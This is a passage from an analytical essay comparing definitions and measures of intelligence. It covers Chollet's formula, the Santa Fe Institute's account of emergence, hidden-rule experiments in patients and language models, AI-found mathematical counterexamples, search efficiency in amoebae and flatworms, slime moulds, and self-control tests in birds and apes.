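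"Probably" is necessary because nobody can calculate $P$ and $E$ for either model, and because the answer depends on the required skill level and the range of tasks, which the formula leaves open. If the requirement is to solve 80% of ARC-AGI-1, Vakde's small model never reaches it and receives no credit, however little data it used. If the tasks include translation, the small model receives no credit for translation, while the large one can spread much of its training over thousands of tasks. Chollet's definition therefore favours the small model only for a narrow range of puzzles and a modest standard of success.

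Running costs can also mislead us about how efficiently a system learns. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a program with no neural network that scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each, about a thousandth of what DeepSeek's model costs per task. The program needs hardly any examples. But Case and Danger built pattern-matchers for core knowledge into it by hand, so much of what it knows is $P$, which lowers its score under Chollet's formula just as experience does.

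## The Santa Fe Institute's account: natural, artificial and collective

Chollet's measure gives credit for learning a task from little information. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico also link intelligence with efficiency, but they mainly mean solving many problems with a few simple concepts. The institute studies complex systems, such as cells, economies and ant colonies, which have many interacting parts.

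The Santa Fe Institute calls one of its research themes "Complex Intelligence: Natural, Artificial, and Collective". It describes the aim as measuring and comparing "unique and species-spanning forms of intelligence", and how to do this is one of the theme's questions. The theme groups these forms together because they all store, process and use information. They range from a single cell, which can sense the direction in which a chemical becomes more concentrated, to "hybrid" systems such as financial markets and health care, in which people, machines and shared tools like mathematics divide the work of remembering and reasoning.

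David Krakauer, the institute's president, goes further and suggests, in the abstract of a talk at the Network Science Institute, that life implies intelligence and that the reverse may also be true. On that view, every bacterium is intelligent, and experiments can only measure how intelligent it is.

### Meetings from 2002 to 2026

The institute's early work on this subject was about groups. In January 2002, two of its researchers and two from NASA organised a workshop called *Collective Cognition*. The organisers noted that people often think better in groups, and sometimes in ways that no isolated person could. They considered modern science the most spectacular case. They thought that a group's cognition depends on its members' abilities, the knowledge they share and who communicates with whom. The workshop's "forward problem" was to predict what a group will do from a description of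 its members. The less understood "inverse problem" was to work out what goals to give each member so that the group does what an engineer wants, such as routing internet traffic well.

In 2018 the Santa Fe Institute chose the complexity of natural and artificial intelligence as its focus for the year. Two workshops followed in 2021. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) reports that speakers from different disciplines at the March workshop each explained what they meant by intelligence, with the aim of developing a taxonomy. *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises the August workshop, which was about how intelligence can arise from interactions among machines, animals or people. One talk treated a single brain as a collective. The Santa Fe Institute's *Workshops explore individual and collective intelligence*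 reports that the participants also discussed which kinds of AI research might help with collective problems such as epidemics.

The current series, "The Nature of Intelligence", consists of six meetings led by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the neuroscientist John Krakauer. Santa Fe Institute's *Investigating the nature of intelligence* (2024) describes the first, held in August 2024. The participants debated the differences between language and thought, between comprehension and competence, and between automatic behaviour and the use of a "world model", an internal picture of one's surroundings that helps predict what will happen. Mitchell said the meeting brought out many disagreements, but Krakauer was hopeful that researchers could find general principles because they now have so many kinds of intelligent behaviour to study.

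The third meeting, in spring 2026, was about AGI. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), the participants disagreed on some points but agreed that many discussions of AGI use a conception of intelligence that researchers who study natural intelligence don't necessarily focus on. AI companies treat intelligence as something that breaks down into small tasks. For cognitive scientists, it also includes learning quickly from other people, working out how tasks fit together and intervening in the physical world. The group plans a position paper.

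The same report says that cognitive scientists avoid an overarching definition of intelligence and prefer comparative experiments. This is a reasonable way to study an octopus, but researchers still have to specify what they are comparing. The two organisers and David Krakauer had already proposed a definition.

### Coarse-graining and emergence

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) bases its definition on coarse-graining, which means replacing many details with a few summary variables that still predict what happens. A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules. Engineers could in principle predict its behaviour by following the position and momentum of every molecule, but they can use bulk properties such as pressure instead. Similarly, economists try to predict recessions from unemployment and interest rates without following each worker.

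In this account, a property is emergent when a system's parts become organised in a way that allows a shorter description of the system, one that still predicts its behaviour without reference to the details. The property need not appear suddenly or surprise anyone.

AI researchers often use "emergence" to mean sudden improvement. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a language model that gets 1% of three-digit additions right with six billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A 13-billion-parameter version gets 8% right, and one with 175 billion gets 80%. Some of this abruptness may come from the scoring. If every answer had three digits and errors in the digits were independent, these scores would correspond to getting about 22%, 43% and 93% of individual digits right, a much less dramatic rise. But Krakauer and colleagues would not count even a real jump as emergence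 unless something inside the model had reorganised.

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and apply the term when at least some of them hold:

- **Scaling:** adding more parts produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
- **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly at some threshold, as water does when it freezes, and the new state calls for a new description.
- **Compression:** the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
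- **Novel bases:** the system discovers a small "alphabet" of elements that it can combine to represent many different things.
- **Generalisation:** abilities that arise from one task also help with different ones.

This test is loose because "at least some" leaves open how many conditions are enough and how to weigh them. The requirement of a coarse-graining is firmer. One candidate is OthelloGPT, a small model that researchers trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which nobody had shown it. Krakauer and colleagues consider this provocative but incomplete evidence. A later analysis described the representation as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the model relies on the representation to choose legal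 moves.

### Molecules, flocks and language models

Krakauer and colleagues call a system "knowledge-out" if its complex behaviour comes from simple parts following simple rules, as when molecules form a fluid. In a "knowledge-in" system, the parts have absorbed structure from a complicated environment through evolution or learning. Brains, economies and language models are knowledge-in systems.

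They also put flocks of birds in this group. Each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to them, so the whole flock steers round obstacles. The classification depends on evolution having shaped the birds' behaviour. Given the three rules, however, the flock's movement follows from many similar parts interacting locally, much as a fluid's does. The boundary between the two kinds therefore depends partly on whether one asks where the rules came from.

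The distinction matters more for language models, because training adjusts billions of parameters individually to fit an enormous amount of human text. In the extreme case, a model could have an internal counterpart for every detail of its training data and never need a summary, so it might perform well without any emergence. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour can't establish emergence and that researchers have to examine its internal workings. Their definition therefore includes mechanism, while universal intelligence depends only on what an agent does.

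### Calculators and mathematicians

A system has an emergent capability when it does a task well by using new internal summaries. It has emergent intelligence when it uses such summaries with little effort across a broad range of problems, often by analogy. For example, physicists use the inverse square law for gravity, electric charge and sound. In each case, doubling the distance from the source cuts its effect to a quarter.

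A calculator has efficient procedures for many kinds of arithmetic, but it can't detect that two of them are alike or adapt one to a new purpose. It is capable but not intelligent, and its capabilities are not emergent, because engineers designed them. A gifted mathematician is often poor at calculation but can explain more and more with a few basic ideas. Krakauer and colleagues summarise this kind of intelligence as "less is more". They think language models have at best emergent capabilities, and see little reason to expect intelligence from them, because developers have trained them to do well on benchmarks and not to do more with less.

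This last step is weaker than the rest. The task a system is trained on doesn't determine how the system performs it, and a model trained to predict many kinds of text might well develop one shared idea because it works better than many separate ones. Krakauer and colleagues say one should look inside a model to answer questions like whether it has done this.

Ten years earlier, David Krakauer had given a broader account in an interview, Nautilus' *Ingenious* (2015). His example was a Rubik's Cube, which has about $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ positions. Someone who turns the faces at random is ignorant. They would eventually solve the cube, but at one turn a second it would probably take around a trillion years. Someone who turns the same face forever is stupid, since this only produces four positions. Intelligence is having rules that guarantee a solution within a certain number of steps. Chis-Ciure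 and Levin's search efficiency is also based on a comparison with random search.

Ignorance is a lack of data, so more data helps. Stupidity is following a rule that gives no better results with more data and may give worse ones. Krakauer's example is the astronomer Percival Lowell, who believed that Martians had built canals. The longer he looked, the more canals he saw, and he took this as confirmation. Stupidity is therefore different from a low score on a scale of intelligence.

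In the interview, Krakauer also objected to defining intelligence as "just what we do". He counted athletes as intelligent because they make hard problems look easy, and said the same of flying birds and swimming marine mammals. But a calculator also has rules that guarantee an answer in a limited number of steps, so it seems to pass the 2015 test and fail the 2025 one. If we credit the calculator's designers instead, we would also have to credit evolution for the bird's flight, as with the *Portia* spider's detours.

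### Learning a hidden rule with and without words

Krakauer and colleagues use an experiment on hidden rules to show that understanding has effects in the brain. A person sees one of four images, presses left or right and finds out whether the choice was correct. Suppose that images A and C require "left", and B and D require "right". Then, without warning, all four answers reverse. A person who has learned four separate associations has to correct each one, but a person who has worked out that there are two sets of rules makes one mistake, for example with image A, and then answers B, C and D correctly the first time they appear after the reversal.

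The researchers describe their experiment in *The shape of our thoughts*. They recorded more than 3,000 neurons in 17 patients who already had electrodes in their brains because of epilepsy. The firing rates of $N$ neurons at one moment define a point in a space with $N$ dimensions. If the brain represents the current set of rules separately from the image, then a change of rules moves this point in roughly the same direction whichever image is on the screen. To test this, one can train a simple classifier to recognise the current rules from brain activity with some of the images, then try it on the others. The classifier succeeded with activity from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, but only in sessions where the patients inferred the reversal. This is a small example of coarse-graining, since one variable replaces four separate corrections.

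In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2020), Bernardi, Benna and colleagues had found a similar organisation in monkeys after extensive training, but some of the patients developed it after a short verbal explanation. Krakauer and colleagues call this "instant" intelligence and say that nobody has yet demonstrated anything like it in a language model.

The human evidence is real but less clear-cut than this suggests. Of the twelve patients who did well enough on the basic task in both sessions to be compared, three had already inferred the reversals before the explanation, five began to do so afterwards, and four never did. Everyone who received the explanation had already spent a whole session on the task, although the second session used new images. No comparison group had a second session without the explanation, so practice may account for part of the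 improvement.

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave people and language models a text version of the task that replaced the images with made-up words such as "baf" and "teq". The models' parameters stayed fixed, but each model's prompt included its earlier choices and their results. The models inferred the reversal less often than people did. In the sessions where they succeeded, their accuracy right after the first mistake was about 80%, against more than 90% for people. Part of this resemblance comes from how the sessions were selected, because Zeng and Wang counted a session as successful if accuracy at that same point was above chance.

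The evidence from inside the models is more informative. When models succeeded, their later layers represented the current rules more consistently across the different words, as the patients' hippocampus did across images. But in unsuccessful sessions, the classifier did no better than chance at applying the rules across conditions in the patients, while a similar classifier for the models was already right about 90% of the time just before the next word appeared. The models often seem to have contained the information without using it.

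Zeng and Wang then trained the models further on other examples of the task, using only the ordinary objective of text prediction. The share of successful sessions rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, and the internal representation of the rules became more consistent. Training that rewarded only this consistency, and not prediction, raised the share to 43.2%, which is good evidence that the representation helps cause the behaviour. The first result also means that training on prediction alone can produce a coarse-graining, which undermines the argument that the way developers train language models makes them unlikely to develop one. Bernardi and colleagues had already found representations like the monkeys' in simulated neural networks.

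The experiment doesn't refute the narrow claim about instruction, because Zeng and Wang's models learned by trial and error within the prompt, whereas the patients changed after an explanation in words. People routinely use language models to follow written instructions for unfamiliar tasks, and Krakauer and colleagues cite research that attributes many of the models' apparent leaps to better use of examples and instructions in the prompt. But this evidence about behaviour doesn't settle their claim, which is about internal organisation. A next experiment could add a sentence to the prompt explaining that all the answers reverse together, and measure the same representations before and after.

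Krakauer and colleagues also remark that people teach one another mathematics with figures and symbols, not by sharing the strengths of the connections between their neurons. A prompt similarly changes a model's activity but not its parameters. The recordings from the patients also measured activity rather than connections, so comparing a model before and after an instruction would be fair.

### Two mathematical results from 2026

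Mathematics is a good test of "less is more" because Krakauer and colleagues chose mathematicians as their model of intelligence. They accepted that some problems may need brute force, and expected language models to be extremely useful for those. Within a year, AI models had settled two famous conjectures that were unlikely to yield to brute force.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance, which makes about $2n$ pairs. If the spacing is one fifth, each of these points has twelve such neighbours, four along the grid lines and eight in diagonal directions because $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$, which makes about $6n$ pairs. With suitable finer grids, the number grows slightly faster than $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does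 much better, meaning that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the number of pairs stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough.

The Decoder reported in May 2026, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the conjecture and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Disproving it means showing that for some fixed $\varepsilon$, arrangements with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs exist for arbitrarily large $n$. This takes a general argument, because even the fastest computer could never establish it by checking arrangements one at a time.

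The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. For example, the map $(x, y) \mapsto (x + y^2,\, y)$ has an inverse, $(u, v) \mapsto (u - v^2,\, v)$, which is also polynomial. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks small regions, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions.

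In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, from the same month, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the example is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. To verify such an example, one calculates the determinant and checks that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means it has no inverse. Even with polynomials of degree at most 3 in three variables, and only −1, 0 and 1 as coefficients, there are $3^{60}$ possible maps to search, or about $4 \times 10^{28}$.

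The solutions fit "less is more" well. A short set of formulas that refutes a general conjecture, and that other people can check quickly, is close to the compact, communicable solution that Krakauer and colleagues take as the hallmark of human intelligence. The training behind it was far from economical. Economy in the solution and economy in the training are separate, but the definition combines them by requiring a capacity to learn and solve problems quickly, parsimoniously and with little energy.

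Needing a lot of resources for training is a disadvantage, but it doesn't make a model's proofs less elegant. It is also hard to decide which resources to count. Krakauer and colleagues point out that brains evolved under selection for efficiency and language models did not. However, evolution was itself a very long and wasteful search, and nobody counts the resources it used when judging a mathematician's achievements. If we count a model's training but not a person's evolution, the comparison will favour the person whatever either of them proves. It would be fairer to report two figures for both, one for the resources used to produce the system and one for the resources it uses to solve a new problem.

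The results are weaker evidence about what happens inside the models. An economical answer can come from an uneconomical process, and Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic researchers who found "massive complexity" behind a model's responses even in simple contexts. A mathematician's brain would also look massively complex if described neuron by neuron, so the relevant test is whether a simpler description predicts what the system does. The two results don't settle that, but they make it hard to maintain that the models are just vast collections of calculators, because no existing procedure would have produced either answer.

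### Human economy as the standard

Krakauer and colleagues define emergent intelligence as the internal use of coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems. This definition names no species or material, so it can apply across species. But the evidence they look for is much more human, with an emphasis on analogies, instruction in a few words, and symbols that pass from one person to another. They describe "less is more" as the hallmark of intelligence for "our cognitively limited species", and end by comparing intelligence to programs that people write mainly for other people to read.

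We value compact ideas, such as those that fit in a sentence, because we can hold only a few things in mind at once and communicate slowly. A system with a larger memory might solve the same problems with less compact ideas. This could be a different way of being intelligent, or it could be the "more with more" that Krakauer and colleagues reject. The definition doesn't specify how compact the ideas must be.

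The standard is also difficult to apply to animals. Monkeys can form much the same neural organisation as people in the hidden-rule task, but they can't acquire it from verbal instruction. If the test includes such instruction, they fail because they lack language, even though they have the coarse-graining that the definition requires. For an ant colony, the difficulty is identifying what uses the summary. Krakauer and colleagues list coordination through chemical traces as a case of emergence, since a few variables can describe how a colony distributes its effort, but that description may be useful to a biologist even if the colony doesn't use it.

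The hidden-rule task can separate these cases without requiring language. Suppose a colony has learned which feeding sites have sugar and which are empty, and the experimenter occasionally switches all the sites at once. If the colony finds one site empty and still has to rediscover each of the others, it is correcting separate associations. If it redirects its ants to the previously empty sites before any ant has revisited them, it is using a summary of the whole arrangement.

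## Problem-solving in cells and animals

To apply Krakauer and colleagues' definition, researchers have to find out which summaries a system uses internally. Measuring how long the system takes to reach a goal is easier. In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) base a measure of intelligence, called search efficiency, on how this time compares with the time the system would take to reach the goal by chance. They have calculated search efficiency for an amoeba and a flatworm.

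### How search efficiency works

The framework comes from the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who in 1972 described human problem-solving as a search through a "problem space". In chess, the states of this space are the possible positions, and the goal is any checkmate. Chis-Ciure and Levin define a problem space by five things:

- the states the system can be in, including where it starts and which states count as the goal
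- the moves that take it from one state to another, each with a cost in time or energy
- the constraints, which are the moves that physics or anatomy rules out
- an evaluation of how good each state is for the system
- a horizon, which is how many steps ahead the system looks.

Newell and Simon treated the last three mainly as part of the solver's strategy. Chis-Ciure and Levin include them in the space itself because organisms often adjust them while solving a problem.

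The score is

$$K = \log_{10}\frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{agent}}},$$

where $\tau_{\text{agent}}$ is the system's average cost of reaching the goal and $\tau_{\text{blind}}$ is the average cost for a searcher that picks at random among the allowed moves. A score of 0 means the system does no better than chance, and each extra point means that it is ten times more efficient. A system that does worse than chance has a negative score.

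For example, take a row of squares numbered from 0 to 100, with a wall at 0 and the goal at 100. A random walker steps left or right with equal probability, except at the wall, where it can only step right. It needs $100^2 = 10{,}000$ steps on average to get from 0 to 100. A walker that heads straight for the goal needs 100, so its score is $\log_{10} 100 = 2$. Without the wall, the random walker would still reach the goal eventually, but it would sometimes wander so far in the wrong direction that its average time, and therefore the other walker's score, would be infinite.

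Chis-Ciure and Levin write that the measure automatically adjusts for the difficulty of the task, but this example suggests that it doesn't. If the goal is 1,000 squares away, the random walker needs a million steps and the directed walker needs 1,000, for a score of 3. The directed walker's score has risen by a point only because it walked straight for longer.

### An amoeba and a flatworm

The amoeba *Dictyostelium* moves toward higher concentrations of a chemical called cyclic AMP. Chis-Ciure and Levin compare the time it takes to reach a goal 100 micrometres away, or about ten cell lengths, with the time a random walker would take. They estimate the random walker's time as $L^2/D$, where $L$ is the distance and $D$ describes how quickly wandering amoebae spread out. Measured values of $D$ are between 30 and 40 square micrometres a minute, which gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. An amoeba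 following the chemical takes about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times faster and scores about 2.2 to 2.3.

They point out that another common formula halves the random walker's time, which lowers the score to between 1.9 and 2.0. The 100 seconds also look too short. Elsewhere in the paper, the cell pushes out a temporary foot about 3 micrometres long every 15 seconds. If it advances by that length each time, the trip takes about 500 seconds and the score is roughly 1.5 or 1.6. This fivefold difference in speed looks small in the score because the score is a logarithm.

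The flatworm *Dugesia japonica* can regrow its head. In one experiment, researchers kept worms in barium chloride, which blocks some of the channels that let ions through cell membranes. Within three days, about 83% of the worms lost their heads. By day 37, they had grown new heads that tolerated barium. About 2,700 genes differed in activity between these heads and normal ones.

To estimate how long a blind search would take, Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires changing the right ten of these 2,700 genes together. There are about $5.6 \times 10^{27}$ possible sets of ten. The worm has around 100,000 stem cells, and each tries one set every 30 hours. Trying every set once would take about $6 \times 10^{27}$ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. The worm took 3.2 million seconds, which gives a score of about 21. This is the source of the paper's claim that even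 simple organisms search between two hundred and a sextillion ($10^{21}$) times more efficiently than chance, or from 2.3 to 21 on the logarithmic scale.

They call the assumption of ten genes very conservative, but the score depends heavily on it. The score would be about 8.6 with five genes and about 44 with twenty. The calculation also assumes that only one set works and that getting nine genes right is no better than getting none. If each change helped a little on its own, the cells could test the genes one at a time and keep whatever worked. With 100,000 cells, one 30-hour round would be enough to test all 2,700 genes, and ten rounds would take less than two weeks. Compared with this procedure, the worm would score slightly below zero, partly because its 37 days include the time it took to grow a head.

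It is also unclear how much of the searching the worm did itself. Chis-Ciure and Levin stress that flatworms don't normally encounter barium, so evolution can't have prepared them for it specifically. But the worms may have inherited a general response to disturbed ion channels that also works for barium. Chollet's formula would count such a response as prior knowledge and lower the worm's score, whereas search efficiency is calculated without any such deduction.

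### A ball rolling downhill

Suppose a ball rolls straight to the bottom of a hill, 100 steps away, and a random walker takes 10,000 steps to get there. The ball scores 2, about the same as the amoeba, though hardly anyone would call the ball intelligent.

Chis-Ciure and Levin define intelligence in words as effective search "despite unforeseen obstacles", which is close to William James's test. The ball fails this test if there is a hollow halfway down, because it rolls in and stays there. Its average cost becomes infinite and its score falls to minus infinity, below that of the random walker, which eventually gets out. So the formula can distinguish a ball from an intelligent system, but only if the observer includes obstacles in the problem space, and the calculation for the amoeba included none.

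Gravity and the shape of the hill determine where the ball goes, while an amoeba has to detect a chemical and spend its own energy moving toward it. The score doesn't measure this difference. On Chis-Ciure and Levin's view, the amoeba's resemblance to the ball is not a coincidence. In a footnote, they equate the best possible search with steepest descent on a mathematical landscape, where height corresponds roughly to how badly a system's internal model fits what it senses.

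Random search is a useful zero point because it doesn't favour any species. But if two systems face the same problem space, $\tau_{\text{blind}}$ is the same for both and cancels out when one subtracts their scores:

$$K_1 - K_2 = \log_{10}\frac{\tau_2}{\tau_1}.$$

The baseline therefore makes no difference when comparing two amoebae on the same task, where one could just compare their times. It matters only when comparing different problem spaces, and there it depends on the observer's choices. Chis-Ciure and Levin admit that the score "is only as good as the null model", meaning the random baseline. In their example of a small brain circuit, a random search could range over the strengths of connections, the firing rates of neurons or whole sequences of spikes, and each would give a different score.

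They see it as a virtue that the formula makes researchers state these choices openly. I think they are right in that an explicit assumption is easier to criticise than a hidden one.

The amoeba's 2 and the flatworm's 21 come from different problem spaces with different baselines, so the gap is not evidence that flatworms are more intelligent than amoebae.

### The cognitive light cone

Search efficiency measures how little searching a system needs to reach a goal, but not how large the goal is. To describe the size of a goal, the biologist Michael Levin uses the term "cognitive light cone". *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) defines it by the most distant events, in space and time, that a system can measure and tries to influence. The name comes from relativity, where a light cone contains every event that a signal from a given point could reach.

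A tick has a very small cone because it senses and acts only on what is right next to it and has little memory. A dog remembers much more, but Levin doubts that it can care about what will happen next month or in the next town. People plan decades ahead, and some worry about the death of the sun.

Levin applies the same idea to the cells of a body. Normally they work together to maintain an organ, which is much larger than any of them and may outlast them all. If a cell loses its electrical connections with its neighbours, its goals can shrink to its own growth and survival, and Levin sees cancer as a case of this. In tadpoles, changing the voltage of certain cells made genetically normal pigment cells spread like a cancer. The opposite change prevented tumours that human cancer genes would have caused. These experiments are good evidence that voltage matters in cancer, but weaker evidence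 that cells have goals, because a biologist could describe the same results as a breakdown in signalling.

The cone is also hard to measure. An Arctic tern flies from one end of the earth to the other, but its goal might be to reach the Antarctic or only to keep heading south. To find out, researchers could carry the bird off course and see whether it corrects. Without such experiments, the size of the cone mostly reflects the observer's guess about the goal.

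### Basal cognition and its critics

Levin's work is part of basal cognition, the study of sensing, memory and problem-solving in living things without a nervous system. Its premise, Reid explains, is that complex cognition evolved from simpler forms, so researchers should start with the simplest organisms and work upward.

Some of the field's best-known experiments are about memory. Scientific American's *Brains are not required when it comes to thinking and solving problems* describes how Levin trained flatworms to cross a rough surface for liver, then cut off their heads. Two weeks later the tails had grown new heads, and these worms went for the food sooner than untrained worms. This shows that the memory doesn't depend entirely on the brain, though nerves elsewhere in the body might have stored it. Slime moulds have no nerves. They normally avoid caffeine, but they lost this aversion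 after crossing a caffeine-lined bridge to reach food, and still lacked it after a year of dormancy.

Chis-Ciure and Levin summarise three criticisms of the field and reply to each. The philosopher Fred Adams argues that words like "memory" and "decision" change their meaning when researchers apply them to cells. He holds that real cognition requires representations, which must be about something, be capable of being wrong, and present that thing in a particular way. For example, someone can recognise Venus as the evening star without knowing that it is also the morning star.

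The reply is that flatworms have something similar. Researchers can alter the electrical pattern in a worm's body so that it still has one head and looks normal, but if they cut it, the middle piece grows two heads. The pattern therefore specifies a future body that differs from the present one. But a thermostat set to 22 degrees in a cold room also stores a state that doesn't exist yet. Nothing in the experiment corresponds to knowing Venus in one way and not another, so the worm doesn't clearly meet Adams's standard. Levin also accepts that some simple memories aren't representations. Slime moulds that get used to crossing salt seem to store the salt itself in their bodies, and the stored salt then guides their behaviour.

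Adams's objection is stronger against calling cells cognitive than against calling them intelligent, because a definition of intelligence based on what a system can do doesn't require representations. Chis-Ciure and Levin concede that high search efficiency doesn't by itself establish cognition in Adams's sense.

Carrie Figdor objects that researchers can't assume a cell and a person share a cognitive function just because their behaviour looks alike. Biologists identify traits partly by their ancestry, and Figdor argues that cognitive functions evolve together with the particular structures that carry them out. Chis-Ciure and Levin answer that cognitive descriptions of cells are hypotheses, which should be judged by whether they lead to new discoveries. They add that the costs and constraints in a problem space tie it to a particular organism.

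The wings of bats and insects evolved separately and have different structures, so it would be a mistake to treat them as the same trait. Engineers can still measure how much lift each produces. Similarly, Figdor's argument is a good reason not to infer a shared mechanism from similar behaviour, but researchers can still compare performance.

The third criticism is empirical. Loy and colleagues reviewed experiments on associative learning, in which an organism learns that one thing predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs did with a bell and food. For single-celled organisms, including bacteria, *Paramecium* and slime moulds, they found clear limitations and at least some failures to replicate. Chis-Ciure and Levin welcome the correction, but add that there is no sharp line between simple learning and cognition. That may be true, but it doesn't resolve the failed replications. The criticism applies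 less to the caffeine result, because getting used to something unpleasant is a simpler kind of learning. The amoeba and flatworm calculations don't depend on associative learning.

### Slime moulds in mazes and on maps

The maze-solving ability of the slime mould *Physarum* is easy to overstate. Scientific American describes it as starting at one end of the maze and exploring until it found food at the other. But according to Reid, the researchers in the original experiment spread the mould through the whole maze before it began to withdraw. *Physarum* did the same in a harder maze based on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. *Current-reinforced random walks for constructing transport networks* reports that after 12 hours only the tubes along the shortest path remained.

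Because the mould began by filling the maze, it had to eliminate routes rather than discover them. Its search efficiency should therefore be compared with that of a baseline that also fills the maze and then withdraws from tubes at random, not with that of a random walker that starts at the entrance.

Reid explains how the mould does this. Its body consists of many small units that expand and contract. Those near food pulse faster, which draws fluid toward them. Tubes that carry a lot of fluid grow thicker, and those that carry little shrink. The shortest connection between two pieces of food carries the most fluid, so it remains.

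Unlike rats in most maze experiments, the moulds never faced the same maze twice. Reid therefore regards these experiments as tests of navigation rather than learning. In some mazes the task is even simpler, because the walls channel the smell of the food along the correct route and the mould only has to follow it. The U-shaped trap is a better test of memory. The mould leaves slime wherever it has been and tends to avoid it later, so the trail serves as an external memory. To check this, researchers coated the whole surface with slime, which hid the mould's own trail.

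In another experiment, researchers arranged food on a plate to match the positions of cities around Tokyo and let the mould connect the pieces, which took about a day. *Rules for biologically inspired adaptive network design* (Tero, Takagi and colleagues, 2010) found that the mould's networks were comparable to the real railway in efficiency, cost and ability to survive a broken link. Discover's *Slime mould attacks simulates Tokyo rail network* reports that a computer model of the tubes produced similar networks using only the rule that faster flow widens a tube and slower flow narrows it.

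This is strong evidence that a simple local rule can balance short routes against spare connections, even though no part of the system has a map. It doesn't show that the mould could plan a railway, because the researchers chose where to put the food and which properties of the two networks to compare.

### Crows, apes and octopuses

Animals with brains can have similar abilities even when they are distantly related. The ancestors of crows and apes separated more than 300 million years ago, yet crows and their relatives rival apes in several tests of memory and of physical and social understanding. Octopuses, which are even more distantly related to both, can learn to unscrew a jar to get food, although most of their neurons are in their arms. Like the planning of *Portia* spiders, these abilities probably evolved separately, which biologists call convergent evolution.

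The largest attempt to rank species on one ability was a 2014 study of self-control by MacLean and colleagues. They gave two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species, as Beran (2015) describes in *The comparative science of “self-control”*. In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The researchers then replace the tube with a transparent one. The animal passes if it still goes round to the end, and fails if it reaches straight for the food and hits the wall. In the A-not-B task, an animal repeatedly finds food in one place, then watches someone move it to another. It fails if it searches in the old place.

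Great apes scored highest, and absolute brain size was the best predictor of a species' score. Brain size relative to body size predicted scores among primates but not across all 36 species. However, 23 of the species were primates and only seven were birds.

In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) therefore gave the cylinder task to three more species of bird: five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws. They compared these birds with the animals in the 2014 study.

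| Species | Correct on the cylinder task | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368.4 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Orangutan | 99.1% | 377.4 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Gorilla | 94.4% | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Grey wolf | 77.3% | 127.1 |
| Western scrub jay | 76.7% | 2.9 |

A gorilla's brain is 94 times as large as a jackdaw's, but the jackdaws did slightly better. Among the ten bird species with scores, those with larger brains still tended to do better. Brain size therefore seems to predict performance reasonably well within some groups of related animals but not across them. One reason may be that brains of the same size can contain very different numbers of neurons. Kabadayi and colleagues suggest that neuron numbers might explain the results better than brain size, though they had no counts for birds.

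Kabadayi and colleagues also conclude that crows and apes share similar basic mechanisms. This goes further than the evidence, since the experiment measured only whether the animals reached for the right part of the tube. And because ravens and chimpanzees both got perfect scores, the task can't show which of them has more self-control.

### What the self-control tasks measure

Animals can fail the cylinder task for reasons other than poor self-control. Zebra finches and three other bird species in the 2014 study improved over their ten trials, which suggests that they were still learning about the tube. The ravens, crows and jackdaws had earlier experience with transparent objects, which may have given them an advantage. Parrots are among the best animals at turning down a small reward now for a larger one later, so *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* asks whether the cylinder task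 is a poor measure of their abilities.

Many researchers use "self-control" to mean waiting for a larger reward. Neither of the 2014 tasks involves such a choice, so Kabadayi and colleagues describe them as tests of motor self-regulation, the more basic ability to hold back an unhelpful movement.

They also criticise the A-not-B task. Each animal had only one trial, compared with ten in the cylinder task, and one of the three containers never held food. An animal that chose this container failed, even though it had no habit of looking there. New Caledonian crows did much better on the task after training to follow the movements of human hands, which suggests that some animals fail because they lose track of the food.

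*Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* interprets the same data differently. In its reanalysis, monkeys and apes were the only group that beat chance on the A-not-B task and the only group in which brain size predicted performance. It cites this as evidence that only monkeys and apes can inhibit such impulses. But the result for birds comes from just three species, with one trial per animal, and the crows' improvement after training is a good reason to doubt that the task measures inhibition alone.

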